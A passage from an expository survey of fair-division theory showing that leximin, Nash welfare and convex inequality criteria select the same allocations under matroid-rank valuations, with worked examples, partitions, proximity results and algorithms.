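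**A chain of swaps can reduce inequality.** Let A be a utilitarian-optimal allocation that isn't leximin, and let L be a leximin allocation. Assume that all bundles in both are clean. Order the agents from worst-off to best-off in A, and let i be the first whose value is different in L. Agent i must have a higher value in L, because otherwise L would be worse than A by leximin.

Let v be agent i's current value. By the second matroid property, some good that i has in L would raise i's value now. Another agent must hold it, because giving i an unassigned good would raise a total that is already as high as possible. What happens next depends on the holder's value:

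- If the holder has at least v + 2, giving the good to i is an equalising transfer.
- If the holder has v or less, the holder has at least as much in L and can replace the lost good with one from their own bundle in L. We then look at whoever holds the replacement.
- If the holder has v + 1, making the swaps so far only exchanges two agents' values. The new allocation contains the same numbers but has more goods where L puts them, so we start again from there.

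Each good that moves goes to the agent who has it in L, so it never has to move again. The process must therefore end, and it can end only when it reaches an agent with at least v + 2. That agent loses one unit, i gains one, and everyone in between has the same total as before.

Benabbou and colleagues' proof of this step assumes that a chain never needs to visit the same agent twice. Zhu and colleagues found this small gap and repaired it. Suppose a student has courses a and c, where a clashes with b and c clashes with d. In a chain, the student could swap a for b and later c for d without a clash. But the original proof considers only the part of the chain between the two visits, where the student gives up c and receives b while still holding a, which clashes with b. The repaired proof allows repeated agents and relies on the fact that no good moves twice.

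The final transfer moves one unit of value from one agent to another whose value is at least two lower, so it lowers every symmetric strictly convex criterion Φ. Any earlier restarts only rearranged the values, which leaves Φ unchanged. An allocation that isn't leximin therefore can't minimise Φ. Since there are finitely many allocations, at least one minimises Φ, and it must be leximin. All leximin allocations have the same values, possibly in a different order, so by symmetry they all minimise Φ.

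The argument for Nash welfare is the same. If agent i had nothing, the transfer raises the number of agents with a positive value. Otherwise that number stays the same and the product rises.

Without the requirement that goods never add more to larger bundles, the criteria can select different allocations. Suppose one agent values each of three goods at 1, and another can use the first two only as a pair, which is worth 1. Each extra good still adds 0 or 1, but giving all three goods to the first agent maximizes total value, with values of (3, 0), while leximin and maximum Nash welfare select (1, 1).

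### A chain in the example with six goods

In the starting allocation, A has the A/C good, B has the A/B good and C has the B/C good, so the value vector is (4, 1, 1). In allocation L, B has both the A/B and B/C goods and C has the A/C good, so the vector is (3, 2, 1).

B has 1 now and 2 in L, so B takes the B/C good from C. C has no more than B and needs a replacement, which in L is the A/C good. A holds that good and has 4, at least two more than B, so the chain ends there. B has gained one unit, A has lost one, and C has swapped one good for another. The vector is now (3, 2, 1), and the sum of squares has fallen from 18 to 14.

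A could also have given the A/C good directly to C, for a vector of (3, 1, 2). But if C can use only one good, C gains nothing from a second. B doesn't want the A/C good, and A holds no other contested good. The only way to reduce the inequality is then for C to exchange goods, as in the chain.

*Truthful and Fair Mechanisms for Matroid-Rank Valuations* (Barman and Verma, 2021) uses a standard result for making such swaps all at once. The result concerns a graph with an arrow from good g to good h if the agent holding g could exchange it for h and still have a clean bundle. If any paths start at a good that agent i could add and end at a good that agent j holds, making every exchange on a shortest one raises i's value by one, lowers j's by one and leaves all other values unchanged.

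A path that is longer than necessary can fail. Suppose a student limited to two courses has a and c, and the only clash is between b and d. The student could exchange a for b or c for d, but not both. A path that requires both exchanges has a shortcut, because the student could exchange a for d directly. A shortest path uses this shortcut, so it avoids the clash.

### The general result for M-convex sets

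Frank and Murota prove the equivalence for any M-convex set, whether or not its vectors come from dividing goods. For a vector in such a set, the following conditions are equivalent:

- No transfer of one unit between agents at least two apart leads to another vector in the set.
- The vector is optimal by leximax.
- The vector is optimal by leximin.
- The vector minimises a given symmetric strictly convex function.
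- The vector is least majorized.

The first condition considers only single one-unit transfers, while the others compare the vector with the whole set. In an M-convex set, a vector that no such transfer can improve is therefore the best overall. This isn't true of every set, as the heirs example shows: neither settlement allows an equalising transfer, yet each is worse than the other by some criterion.

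Frank and Murota credit Tamir with proving that a least majorized vector exists in these sets. They add a way to verify that a vector is optimal without searching for transfers. They divide the agents into layers from best-off to worst-off, so that values within a layer differ by at most 1. The vector is optimal if the first layer has the smallest total possible, the first two layers together have the smallest total possible, and so on.

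For (3, 2, 1), the layers are A alone, followed by B and C. A has 3, the least it can have in any efficient allocation, and the three agents always have 6 in total. B and C therefore have at most 3 between them in any other efficient allocation, and no whole-number split of 3 is more even than 2 and 1.

The criteria still select the same allocations when individual agents have minimum or maximum values, provided that some vector meets all these limits, because the remaining vectors form another M-convex set. For example, if C may have at most 1, five of the seven vectors remain, and every convex criterion selects (3, 2, 1).

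### Criteria that need only the transfer property

The proof uses strict convexity only to show that an equalising transfer lowers the score. It therefore works for every strongly Pigou–Dalton criterion, including the sum of pairwise differences.

Zhu and colleagues give a shorter proof for agents who value a bundle by counting the goods in it that they want. They define a narrowing transfer as a chain of agents in which each passes a good to the next, with the first losing one unit of value and the last gaining one. The first must start with at least two more units than the last. An allocation is stable if no narrowing transfer is possible. They prove that, for every strongly Pigou–Dalton criterion, the optimal allocations are exactly the stable ones.

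An unstable allocation can't be optimal, because a narrowing transfer would improve it. To show that a stable allocation is optimal, suppose it isn't leximin and compare it with one that is. For each good that the two allocations give to different agents, draw an arrow from its current holder to its holder in the leximin allocation. The arrows form cycles, which change nobody's value, and paths, each of which moves one unit of value from its first agent to its last. We can join paths until no agent is at the start of one and the end of another.

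If we carry out the paths one by one, at least one of them improves the allocation by leximin. Just before we carry out that path, its first agent has at least two more than its last. Earlier paths can only have lowered the first agent's value and raised the last agent's, so the gap was at least as large in the original allocation. That allocation therefore already had a narrowing transfer and wasn't stable.

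Babaioff and colleagues independently showed that the criteria agree, using Lorenz dominance. An allocation is Lorenz-dominating if, for every k, its k worst-off agents together have at least as much as the k worst-off agents in any other allocation. For (3, 2, 1), these sums are 1, 3 and 6, and no other allocation of the six goods has a higher sum for any k.

Such an allocation is optimal by all the main standards, whatever the agents' valuations. When k is the number of agents, the condition means that the total is as high as possible. The other conditions mean that the allocation's vector is least majorized among allocations with that total, so it minimises every convex criterion. The allocation is also leximin, because a leximin improvement would raise one of the sums. It maximises Nash welfare because it has as few zeros as possible and the largest product of positive values.

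A Lorenz-dominating allocation need not exist. The example with the house and the football has none, and the allocation with the highest total there leaves agent 1 with nothing. Babaioff and colleagues prove that a Lorenz-dominating allocation always exists under matroid rank valuations.

There may be several Lorenz-dominating allocations, and how a rule chooses among them affects whether agents can gain by misreporting what they want. Babaioff and colleagues give an example with three agents who all want the same two goods. The rule gives priority to agents who report wanting only one good, and then to agents with lower numbers. If everyone is honest, agents 1 and 2 get one good each. Agent 3 can get a good by pretending to want only one. Choosing by a fixed order of priority instead prevents this.

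### Finding an optimum as a minimum-cost flow

Since all the criteria select the same allocations, an algorithm can use whichever is easiest to compute. For agents who value a bundle by the number of goods in it that they want, Zhu and colleagues minimise the sum over agents of h(h − 1)/2, where h is the number of goods an agent gets.

A minimum-cost flow that carries all the goods gives an optimal allocation. One unit of flow goes from a source to each good, then to an agent who wants it, and then to a sink. Each agent has m connections to the sink, where m is the number of goods. Each connection can carry one unit, at a cost of 0 for the first, 1 for the second, 2 for the third and so on. An agent who receives three goods therefore adds 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 to the total cost.

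The algorithm adds one good at a time and may move earlier ones to other agents. In the example with six goods, suppose the A/B good comes first and goes to A at a cost of 0. Only A wants the next good. Giving A both goods would raise the total cost to 1, so the algorithm moves the A/B good to B, who has nothing, and gives A the new one. The total cost stays at 0. After all six goods, the total cost is 4, with 3 for A's three goods, 1 for an agent with two and 0 for an agent with one.

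Each round searches the agents reachable through such changes for the one whose extra good would increase the criterion least. With m goods and n agents, the network has about mn connections, so each search takes O(mn) time and all m rounds take O(m²n).

Fast methods also exist for other matroid rank valuations. When each agent is a group whose members can each use one good, Benabbou and colleagues add the individual members to the network. Babaioff and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for all matroid rank valuations with a compact description. The problem becomes much harder if goods can be worth 0, 1 or 2. According to Zhu and colleagues, Golovin proved that even guaranteeing the worst-off agent appreciably more than half of the best possible minimum is then NP-hard.

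### Agreement with very unequal goods

The criteria can also agree when goods have very different values. *Easier, but Not Easy* (Aggarwal, Vaish and Yadav, 2026) studies lexicographic valuations, under which each good is worth more than all lower-ranked goods combined. If all n agents have the same lexicographic valuation and there are at least n goods, every maximum Nash welfare allocation gives each of the n − 1 best goods to a different agent and all the other goods to the remaining agent. With three agents and goods worth 8, 4, 2 and 1, the agents receive bundles worth 8, 4 and 3.

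Aggarwal and colleagues prove this for Nash welfare, but a short argument extends it to every convex criterion. All allocations that hand out every good have the same total value. In each, the k best goods belong to at most k agents, so the k best-off agents together have at least the value of those goods. The allocation described above gives them exactly that amount for every k below n. Its value vector is therefore least majorized, even though the best-off agent in the example has at least twice as much as either of the others.

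Criteria can select different allocations even when the agents rank the goods in the same order. Suppose agent 1 values two goods at 2 and 1, and agent 2 values them at 10 and 4. Leximin gives the better good to agent 1 and the other to agent 2, for values of (2, 4). Maximum Nash welfare swaps the goods, for values of (1, 10), because the product of the values is then 10 instead of 8. The total is highest only when agent 2 gets both goods, for values of (0, 14), so every convex criterion restricted to utilitarian-optimal allocations selects that allocation.

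### The criteria can still rank other allocations differently

In the example with six goods, the convex criteria agree on the whole ranking, except that minus the sum of logarithms ranks all vectors containing a zero equally. With more agents, the criteria can rank some allocations in opposite orders.

Frank and Murota give an M-convex set of four vectors that can arise from dividing nine goods among four agents, A, B, C and D. A and B each have two goods that nobody else wants, and C has three. Only A and D want one of the remaining two goods, and only B and C want the other.

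| A/D good goes to | B/C good goes to | Value vector (A, B, C, D) | Sum of squares | Leximax rank | Leximin rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | B | (2, 3, 3, 1) | 23 | 1 | 1 |
| A | B | (3, 3, 3, 0) | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| D | C | (2, 2, 4, 1) | 25 | 3 | 2 |
| A | C | (3, 2, 4, 0) | 29 | 4 | 4 |

All three criteria rank the first allocation highest, but they rank the second and third differently. This matters if the best allocation is unavailable. Suppose the goods have already gone to A and C, as in the last row, and only one of them can still be moved. Moving the A/D good to D lowers the sum of squares by 4, while moving the B/C good to B lowers it by only 2. Leximin also ranks the first move higher, because it raises D's value from 0 to 1. Leximax ranks the second move higher, because it reduces the largest value from 4 to 3.

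## The set of optimal value vectors for divisible and for indivisible goods

When every convex criterion selects the same allocations, we can find the optimal value vectors without choosing a criterion. If all the goods are divisible, there is exactly one optimal vector. If all of them are indivisible, there are usually several, but no agent's value differs by more than 1 between any two of them. If some goods are divisible and others are indivisible, different criteria can select different allocations.

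### One vector for divisible goods

If every good in the example with six goods is divisible, the values no longer have to be whole numbers, and the feasible vectors fill the base-polyhedron. This set is convex, so each criterion has a single best vector, which is (3, 1.5, 1.5) for all of them.

Frank and Murota (2022), in *Decreasing Minimization on Base-Polyhedra*, trace the general result to Fujishige, who proved in 1980 that leximin, leximax and the sum of squares select the same vector on every base-polyhedron. Maruyama proved the same for every symmetric strictly convex function. Megiddo had already studied the special case of finding a maximum flow in a network with several sources, where the amounts leaving the sources should be leximin. If the sources are agents and each good can absorb one unit from the agents who want it, this is the problem of allocating divisible goods that are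 each worth 0 or 1 to each agent. Dutta and Ray studied the same vector in game theory, for games in which the amounts that groups can secure by themselves are supermodular.

The criteria agree because the best-off agents together hold as little as possible at an optimum. Let m minimize one criterion. No value can move from a better-off agent to a worse-off one, since that would lower the score. On a base-polyhedron, it follows that the agents at or above any given level in m together hold no more in m than in any other feasible vector.

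The graph of the sum of the k largest entries against k is, for m, a straight line across each set of agents with equal values. For x, the graph is concave, because each entry is no larger than the one before. The graph for x is at or above the line at both ends of each straight piece, so it is at or above it in between. Every feasible vector therefore majorizes m. For example, the sums are 4, 5 and 6 for (4, 1, 1), and 3, 4.5 and 6 for (3, 1.5, 1.5).

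Divisibility also removes a disagreement between leximin and leximax under unequal entitlements. In the earlier example of two indivisible goods that both agents want, with the second agent's value doubled, leximin selects (1, 2) and leximax selects (2, 0). If the goods are divisible, both rules give the first agent 4/3 and the second 2/3, so their weighted values are equal. Frank and Murota note that leximin and leximax agree on every base-polyhedron, whatever the weights.

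### The principal partition

We can find the common optimum by looking for the group whose lowest possible average is highest. As before, p(X) is the least total that group X can have in an efficient allocation, so its lowest possible average is p(X)/|X|, where |X| is the number of members. At least one member must have this much or more, so no efficient allocation can bring the largest value below the highest of these averages.

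In the example with six goods, A alone has an average of 3. The average is 2 for A and B, for A and C, and for all three agents, and lower for the other groups. We therefore fix A's value at 3, so A gets only the three uncontested goods, the A/B good goes to B, and the A/C good goes to C. With the B/C good, B and C have three goods between them, an average of 1.5. Each alone is sure of only 1, so 1.5 is the highest remaining average, and both get that value.

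If several groups tie for the highest average, supermodularity implies that their union has the same average, so we fix the values of the largest such group. Each later group has a strictly lower average, because otherwise adding it to the previous group would have produced a larger group with at least as high an average.

The groups found in this way form the principal partition, and their averages are the critical values. Fujishige proved that each agent's value in the common optimum equals their group's critical value.

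There is also a definition that doesn't proceed in steps. For each number λ, find the group that maximises

p(X) − λ|X|,

which is how far the group's least total exceeds λ per member. As λ falls, this group grows. In the example, it is empty when λ is above 3, contains only A when λ is between 1.5 and 3, and contains everyone when λ is below 1.5. The critical values, 3 and 1.5, are where it changes.

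Checking every group quickly becomes impractical, since 30 agents form more than a billion groups. Fujishige's decomposition algorithm avoids this. It starts from the overall average, which is 2 in the example, and finds the group X that maximises p(X) − 2|X|. If the maximum is 0, everyone can have the average. Here the maximum is 1, for A alone, so the algorithm splits the problem in two. A gets 3, and the algorithm repeats the procedure for B and C, whose average is 1.5. The algorithm makes at most n − 1 splits for n agents, and fast methods exist for finding the group at each step.

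Frank and Murota's example of directing the edges of a graph also describes four agents dividing eight goods. Agents 1 and 2 both want the first five goods. Of the other three, agents 2 and 3 want one, agents 3 and 4 want another, and agents 4 and 1 want the last. Agents 1 and 2 have the highest average, 5/2. Agents 3 and 4 then share the remaining three goods, so the best vector when the goods are divisible is (2.5, 2.5, 1.5, 1.5).

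### The canonical partition

If the goods are indivisible, agents in the same group can't always have the same value. Frank and Murota define a canonical partition for this case. They first round the highest average up to a whole number β. Their first group is the smallest one that maximises

p(X) − (β − 1)|X|.

In every optimum, each member of this group has value β or β − 1, and the maximum is the number of members with value β. The procedure then repeats for the remaining agents, counting only what they must receive beyond the least total of the groups already found. The rounded values are called essential values.

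In the example with six goods, the highest average is 3, so β is 3. The expression p(X) − 2|X| is 1 for A and at most 0 for every other group, so A forms the first group and has 3. The highest remaining average is 1.5, which rounds up to 2, so the next step subtracts |X| instead of 2|X|. B and C together must receive 3 more, which gives 3 − 2 = 1, while either of them alone gives 0. They form the second group, and one of them has 2 and the other has 1. The optimal vectors are therefore (3, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 2).

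Frank and Murota prove that the canonical partition also follows directly from the principal one. Rounding every critical value up gives the essential values, and merging groups whose values round to the same number gives the canonical partition. This is because the canonical partition uses the same maximising groups as the principal one, but only for whole-number values of λ.

No groups merge in the example, since the critical values 3 and 1.5 round up to 3 and 2. If A had only two uncontested goods, the critical values would be 2 for A and 1.5 for B and C. Both round up to 2, so all three agents would form one canonical group, in which two agents have 2 and one has 1. The optimal vectors would be (2, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 2). The vector (1, 2, 2) contains the same numbers but isn't feasible, because A must get both uncontested goods.

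A feasible whole-number vector is optimal exactly when each canonical group, together with all the groups before it, has the least total possible, and each agent has either their group's essential value or one less. For the eight goods, the essential values are 3 and 2, so agents 1 and 2 split five units as 3 and 2, and agents 3 and 4 split three units as 2 and 1. This gives four optimal vectors: (3, 2, 2, 1), (3, 2, 1, 2), (2, 3, 2, 1) and (2, 3, 1, 2).

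### Who gets the extra unit

Two optima can therefore differ by at most 1 for any agent. Zhu and colleagues prove this directly for agents who value a bundle by the number of goods in it that they want. Suppose an agent had 5 in one optimum and 3 in another. To turn the first optimum into the second, the agent would have to give up one good along each of two chains of reassignments. Neither chain can change the score, so the first must end at an agent with 4 and the second at an agent with 3. But then the second chain alone would reduce inequality in the first allocation, so that allocation wasn't optimal.

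We can describe all the optima at once by subtracting a fixed vector whose entry for each agent is one less than that agent's essential value. In the example with six goods, this vector is (2, 1, 1), and subtracting it from (3, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 2) leaves (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). A and B have an extra unit in the first optimum, and A and C have one in the second.

Frank and Murota prove that these sets of agents are the bases of a matroid, which are the largest sets that the matroid allows. This matroid's elements are agents, whereas the elements of the matroids behind the agents' valuations are goods. If an agent belongs to one base but not to a second, we can replace that agent in the first base with someone who belongs only to the second, and the result is again a base. We can therefore go from any optimum to any other by moving one unit at a time, and the vector is optimal at every step.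 For example, (3, 2, 2, 1) becomes (2, 3, 2, 1) and then (2, 3, 1, 2).

With indivisible goods, there can be many optimal value vectors. If 20 agents all want the same ten goods, any ten of them can have one good each, which gives 184,756 optimal vectors. If the goods were divisible, the only optimal vector would be the one where everyone gets half a good.

Some agents may have the same value in every optimum, as A does in the example. Frank and Murota prove that this value is the essential value, never one less, because every member of a canonical group reaches the essential value in at least one optimum.

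### How close the two kinds of optimum are

Write z* for the best vector when the goods are divisible. According to the proximity theorem of Frank and Murota, every whole-number optimum z satisfies

⌊zᵢ*⌋ ≤ zᵢ ≤ ⌈zᵢ*⌉ for every agent i,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The optima therefore lie in a box around z* whose sides have length 0 or 1. If an agent's value in z* is a whole number, the agent has exactly that value in every whole-number optimum.

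The upper bound holds because an agent's essential value is their critical value rounded up. For the lower bound, we negate all the values and apply the same argument. Negation turns leximax into leximin, which selects the same vectors, and rounding up into rounding down.

In the example with six goods, the box runs from (3, 1, 1) to (3, 2, 2). Only two of the seven feasible vectors are in it, and both are optimal. But a feasible vector in the box need not be optimal. In the example with eight goods, the box runs from (2, 2, 1, 1) to (3, 3, 2, 2) and contains the feasible vector (3, 3, 1, 1), whose sum of squares is 20, compared with 18 for the optimal vectors.

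The proximity theorem is useful for computation because it narrows the search for a whole-number optimum to vectors near the divisible optimum. A simple way to find a whole-number optimum is to keep making equalising transfers of one unit until none is possible. Frank and Murota show that this can take very long when the numbers are large. If two agents want the same two million goods and one of them starts with everything, reaching an equal split takes a million transfers. With divisible goods, the best vector gives each agent half of the total, and the proximity theorem implies that this is also the whole-number optimum.

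If rounding is needed, the only remaining choice is which agents to round up. Raising a value from k to k + 1 adds 2k + 1 to the sum of squares, so we consider the agents in increasing order of their rounded-down values. We round each one up if some feasible vector in the box rounds up that agent and all those already chosen. The matroid structure guarantees that this finds an optimum.

For the eight goods, we start from (2, 2, 1, 1) and have two units left. Agent 3 can have one. Agent 4 can't have the other because agents 1 and 2 need at least five units between them, so it goes to agent 1, which gives the vector (3, 2, 2, 1). The number of steps depends on the number of agents, not on how large their values are.

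Zhu and colleagues instead use indivisible goods to find the optimum for divisible ones. They cut each good into 2n² equal pieces, where n is the number of agents, and treat the pieces as indivisible. Each critical value is a number of goods divided by a number of agents, so two different critical values are at least 1/n² apart. An optimal allocation of the pieces gives every agent a value within 1/(2n²) of their critical value, which is close enough to identify the groups. Dividing each group's number of goods by its number of members then gives the exact values. For m goods, the method takes O(m²n⁵) time, compared with O(m³·⁵n⁵·⁵) for one based on linear programming.

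### Goods that stay within a layer

The value vector can rule out many allocations, though it doesn't determine who gets which good. Zhu and colleagues study the case where each agent's value is the number of goods they receive that they want, and divide the agents into layers. For each number d, one layer contains the agents whose value is d in every optimum, and another contains those whose value is d in some optima and d − 1 in others. They prove that each good goes to the same layer in every optimum.

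In the example with six goods, A is in one layer with the three uncontested goods. B and C are in another layer with the A/B, A/C and B/C goods. A wants the A/B and A/C goods but gets neither in any optimum.

Goods can't change layers because the agents in the top layers, counting down from the best-off, together have the least total value possible in every optimum. For agents who count goods, this total is the number of goods that nobody outside those layers wants. Those goods would be wasted on anyone else, so the agents in the top layers must hold exactly those goods.

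The layers are sometimes finer than the canonical groups. If A had only two uncontested goods, all three agents would form one canonical group, but A would still form a layer alone because A's value would never change.

We can find the layers from a single optimum by checking which agents could pass a unit, directly or through others, to someone with one unit less. In (3, 2, 1), B can pass the B/C good to C, so both their values can change. A can't pass anything, because nobody else wants A's three goods.

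Optimal allocations can also be counted one layer at a time, since the total is the product of the numbers for each layer. But counting within a layer can still be very hard, because it includes counting the ways to match agents with goods so that each agent gets one they want, and no fast method is known for that.

Zhu and colleagues note that goods don't always stay within layers under matroid rank valuations. Suppose A wants three goods, while B wants the first two but can use only one of them. The efficient value vectors are (3, 0) and (2, 1), and every optimum has (2, 1). A and B are therefore in different layers, but B can have either of the first two goods. A gets at least 2 in every efficient allocation even though only the third good is wanted by A alone, so we can't tell from A's total which goods A must have.

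### Breaking ties

Convex criteria can't choose between optima that differ only in who gets the extra units, so we need a second criterion to do this. Suppose each unit that goes to agent i has a cost cᵢ, such as for delivery, and we want the cheapest optimum. Frank and Murota find it with the greedy method for matroids. They go through the agents from cheapest to most expensive and give each one an extra unit if there is an optimum in which that agent and all those already chosen have one. If delivering to C costs less than delivering to B, the method gives (3, 1, 2).

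Zhu and colleagues get the same result by changing the costs in their network of goods and agents. Agent i's kth good costs (k − 1)M + cᵢ instead of k − 1. If M is large enough, the minimum-cost flow is still optimal for the convex criteria, and the delivery costs cᵢ only break ties.

The greedy method also works with a priority order. With the eight goods and the order 2, 1, 4, 3, agent 2 gets an extra unit. Agent 1 can't get one too, because agents 1 and 2 together have only five units in any optimum. The other extra unit goes to agent 4, so the value vector is (2, 3, 1, 2). For every k, no other optimum gives extra units to more of the first k agents in the order. Agents near the end of the order are at a disadvantage, but each loses at most one unit.

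Costs that depend on which agent gets which good are harder to handle, because allocations with the same value vector can then have different costs. Frank and Murota treat this case as a separate problem and give a fast algorithm for it.

### Lotteries over the optima

A group can draw lots to avoid favouring anyone. In the example with six goods, tossing a coin for the B/C good leads to (3, 2, 1) or (3, 1, 2). The expected values are (3, 1.5, 1.5), the same as the best vector for divisible goods. In the example with eight goods, a coin toss between (3, 2, 2, 1) and (2, 3, 1, 2) gives expected values of (2.5, 2.5, 1.5, 1.5).

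Frank and Murota prove that the optimum for divisible goods is a weighted average of whole-number optima. In both kinds of optimum, each canonical group together with those before it has the smallest possible total, and each agent's value is between the essential value and one less. The vectors in the base-polyhedron that meet these two conditions form a smaller base-polyhedron whose corners are exactly the whole-number optima. Every point in this smaller polyhedron is a weighted average of its corners.

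According to Zhu and colleagues, Halpern and colleagues proved a related result for maximum Nash welfare when each agent's value is the number of goods they receive that they want. Given an optimal allocation of divisible goods, Halpern and colleagues' method quickly finds a lottery over optimal allocations of indivisible goods in which each agent's chance of getting a good equals the fraction of it they receive in the divisible allocation. Agents with equal values in the divisible allocation therefore have equal expected values in the lottery.

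This isn't possible for every set of value vectors. When the heirs use the sum of cubes, their best lottery selects the settlement worth (1, 1, 4) nearly a third of the time, although that settlement isn't optimal by that criterion.

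## When the criteria disagree, and how close one allocation can come to satisfying all

Convex criteria can select different allocations when some goods are divisible and others aren't, when extra rules restrict the division, or when goods are worth more to some agents than to others. In these cases there may be no allocation that is best by every criterion, but there is often one that comes within a known factor of the best result for a large class of welfare functions.

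### Divisible and indivisible goods together

Kawase and colleagues give an example with five agents, five indivisible goods and three divisible ones. Agents 1 to 4 want all eight goods, while agent 5 wants only the indivisible ones. Agent 5 therefore always gets a whole number of goods, and the other four can share the rest equally. Another version has only two divisible goods.

| Divisible goods | Agent 5 gets | Each other agent gets | Sum of squares | Product |
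|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 7/4 | 13.25 | 9.38 |
| 3 | 2 | 6/4 | 13 | 10.13 |
| 2 | 1 | 6/4 | 10 | 5.06 |
| 2 | 2 | 5/4 | 10.25 | 4.88 |

Leximax gives agent 5 one good in both versions, because a second good would raise the largest value to 2. Leximin gives agent 5 two goods in both versions, because that raises the smallest value. The sum of squares gives agent 5 the whole number of goods closest to the average value. With three divisible goods the average is 1.6, so agent 5 gets two goods, as leximin does, and with two divisible goods the average is 1.4, so agent 5 gets one, as under leximax.

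The product switches in the same way, but other familiar criteria don't. With two divisible goods, the Atkinson index gives agent 5 one good if ε is 3 and two goods if ε is 4. So people who agree to use this index can still disagree about the allocation.

None of these allocations has an equalising transfer. When agent 5 has 1 and the others have 7/4 each, moving a small amount to agent 5 would reduce inequality, but agent 5 can use only whole goods, and moving a whole good makes agent 5 the best-off agent. This can't happen when all the goods are indivisible and worth 0 or 1, because moving one unit from a better-off agent to a worse-off one either narrows the gap or only swaps their values.

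Dividing the two kinds of goods separately doesn't solve the problem. If three agents all want the same divisible good and the same indivisible good, the fairest division of the divisible good alone gives each agent a third. Giving the indivisible good to one of them then produces (4/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is less equal than (1, 1/2, 1/2).

### How far the optima can differ

Kawase and colleagues prove that when goods are worth 0 or 1, the proximity theorem for indivisible goods also holds for mixed goods, whichever convex criterion is used. Optimal allocations under two criteria can therefore differ by at most 1 in any agent's value, and they give the same value to an agent who would have a whole number if all the goods were divisible. In the example with three divisible goods, everyone would have 1.6 if all the goods were divisible, so every optimal value is between 1 and 2.

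The proof starts with an agent whose value is above some whole number, say 2, and an agent whose value is below it, linked by a chain of possible exchanges. Moving one unit along the chain might overshoot, for instance by changing values of 2.3 and 1.8 to 1.3 and 2.8. Kawase and colleagues correct this by moving divisible goods among the agents who started above 2, and among those who started below it, so that nobody ends up on the other side of 2. Some values are then closer to 2 than they were at the start and none is further away, so every convex criterion gives a lower score. An optimal allocation therefore can't contain such a chain.

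Each good also goes to the same canonical group of agents under every convex criterion, so the choice of criterion can affect only how goods are divided within a group.

### Finding an optimum for mixed goods

Finding an optimal allocation is NP-hard for every convex criterion, even if the indivisible goods are identical, meaning that each agent wants either all of them or none. Kawase and colleagues prove this using three-dimensional matching, a problem for which no fast method is known. For example, given equal numbers of drivers, vans and routes, and a list of workable combinations of one of each, the problem is to decide whether some selection of combinations uses every driver, van and route exactly once.

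They turn this question into a problem of dividing goods:

- Each combination has five agents who all want the same three divisible goods. One of the five also wants the indivisible goods, and there are as many indivisible goods as there are drivers.
- Each driver, van or route has two agents who share one divisible good. One of the two also wants the divisible goods of every combination that includes that driver, van or route.

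The aim is to give each indivisible good to a different agent and exactly 0.6 to everyone else. A combination is selected if one of its five agents gets an indivisible good. The other four then need a total of 2.4 from the combination's three divisible goods, which leaves 0.6. In an unselected combination, all five agents need 0.6 each, which uses up all three goods. The two agents for each driver, van or route need a total of 1.2 but have only one good of their own, so they need another 0.2. The 0.6 left over in a selected combination is exactly enough to provide 0.2 each for its driver, van and route. Everyone can therefore get the right amount only if the selected combinations use every driver, van and route exactly once.

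If such an allocation exists, every convex criterion selects it. The difficulty therefore doesn't come from disagreement between criteria, and the same proof covers Nash and egalitarian welfare.

The problem is much easier if the divisible goods are identical. All of them then go to one canonical group, and the other groups can divide their goods as if everything were indivisible. In the group that gets the divisible goods, the agents who receive them must all have the same value, or an equalising transfer would be possible. Only two numbers then matter: how many indivisible goods go to agents who also want the divisible ones, and how many of these agents reach the group's essential value with indivisible goods alone. Kawase and colleagues' method tries every pair of numbers and uses Φ to compare the results. In the five-agent example, this leaves only two candidates for each version, which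 are shown in the table.

### Rules that link two divisions

Extra rules can make the criteria disagree even if all the goods are of one kind. For example, leximin and leximax disagree on the pair of vectors discussed earlier, (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 1, 1), which Frank and Murota obtain as the intersection of two M-convex sets. Adding 1 to every entry gives (3, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 2, 2), which could come from a work schedule.

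Suppose four workers, A, B, C and D, share six morning shifts and six afternoon shifts, and each worker must take as many morning shifts as afternoon shifts. In each half of the day, two shifts are open only to A, one only to C and one only to D. Of the other two morning shifts, one is open to A or C and the other to B or D. Of the other two afternoon shifts, one is open to A or D and the other to B or C.

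If A takes the A/C shift in the morning, A must also take the A/D shift in the afternoon. C and D then have one shift each in one half of the day and can't have more in the other, so B takes the B/C and B/D shifts. This gives (3, 1, 1, 1). If C takes the A/C shift, the same reasoning leads to (2, 0, 2, 2).

The sums of the one, two, three and four largest entries are 3, 4, 5 and 6 for the first vector and 2, 4, 6 and 6 for the second. Neither vector majorizes the other, so there is no least majorized vector.

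If each half of the day were divided on its own, every convex criterion would select (2, 1, 2, 1) for the morning and (2, 1, 1, 2) for the afternoon. But the rule that links the two halves excludes both allocations.

Splitting shifts doesn't restore agreement either. The possible vectors are then (3 − t, 1 − t, 1 + t, 1 + t) for t between 0 and 1. This set is convex, so each convex criterion has a single best vector, but leximin selects t = 0, the sum of squares selects t = 1/2 and leximax selects t = 1.

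### Goods worth more to some agents

The criteria can also disagree when a useful good adds more for one agent than for another. In an example from Benabbou and colleagues, agent 1 values three of four goods at 1 each, and agent 2 values all four at 3 each. Four common rules lead to four different allocations:

| Goods for agent 1 | Value vector | Total | Selected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 12) | 12 | Largest sum |
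| 1 | (1, 9) | 10 | Largest sum of square roots |
| 2 | (2, 6) | 8 | Maximum Nash welfare |
| 3 | (3, 3) | 6 | Leximin |

Only one allocation has the largest total, so a convex criterion restricted to utilitarian-optimal allocations must leave agent 1 with nothing.

We could restore agreement by dividing each agent's values by the amount a useful good adds for that agent. Every useful good would then be worth 1, and all convex criteria would give each agent two goods, as maximum Nash welfare already does. But this rescaling ignores that agent 2 gains three times as much from each good, which matters if the original values are comparable.

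In the earlier example of Alice, Bob and Charlie, leximin and maximum Nash welfare agree. Only one allocation, apart from swapping Alice and Bob, gives all three people something, so both rules select it. Its values are 2, 1 and 0.1, for a total of 3.1, which is 37% below the utilitarian maximum of 4.9. Compared with the utilitarian-optimal allocation in which Alice also has item 1, it raises Bob's value from 0 to 1 and lowers Charlie's from 2.9 to 0.1.

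### Coming within a factor of every welfare function

When no allocation is best by every standard, we can ask how close a single allocation can come to meeting them all. *Fair Multi-agent Persuasion with Submodular Constraints* (Bai, Munagala and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of approximate majorization that goes back to Goel and Meyerson. A value vector is within a factor α if, for every k, the sum of its k smallest values is at least 1/α times the corresponding sum for any other feasible vector. If α is 1, the allocation is Lorenz-dominating.

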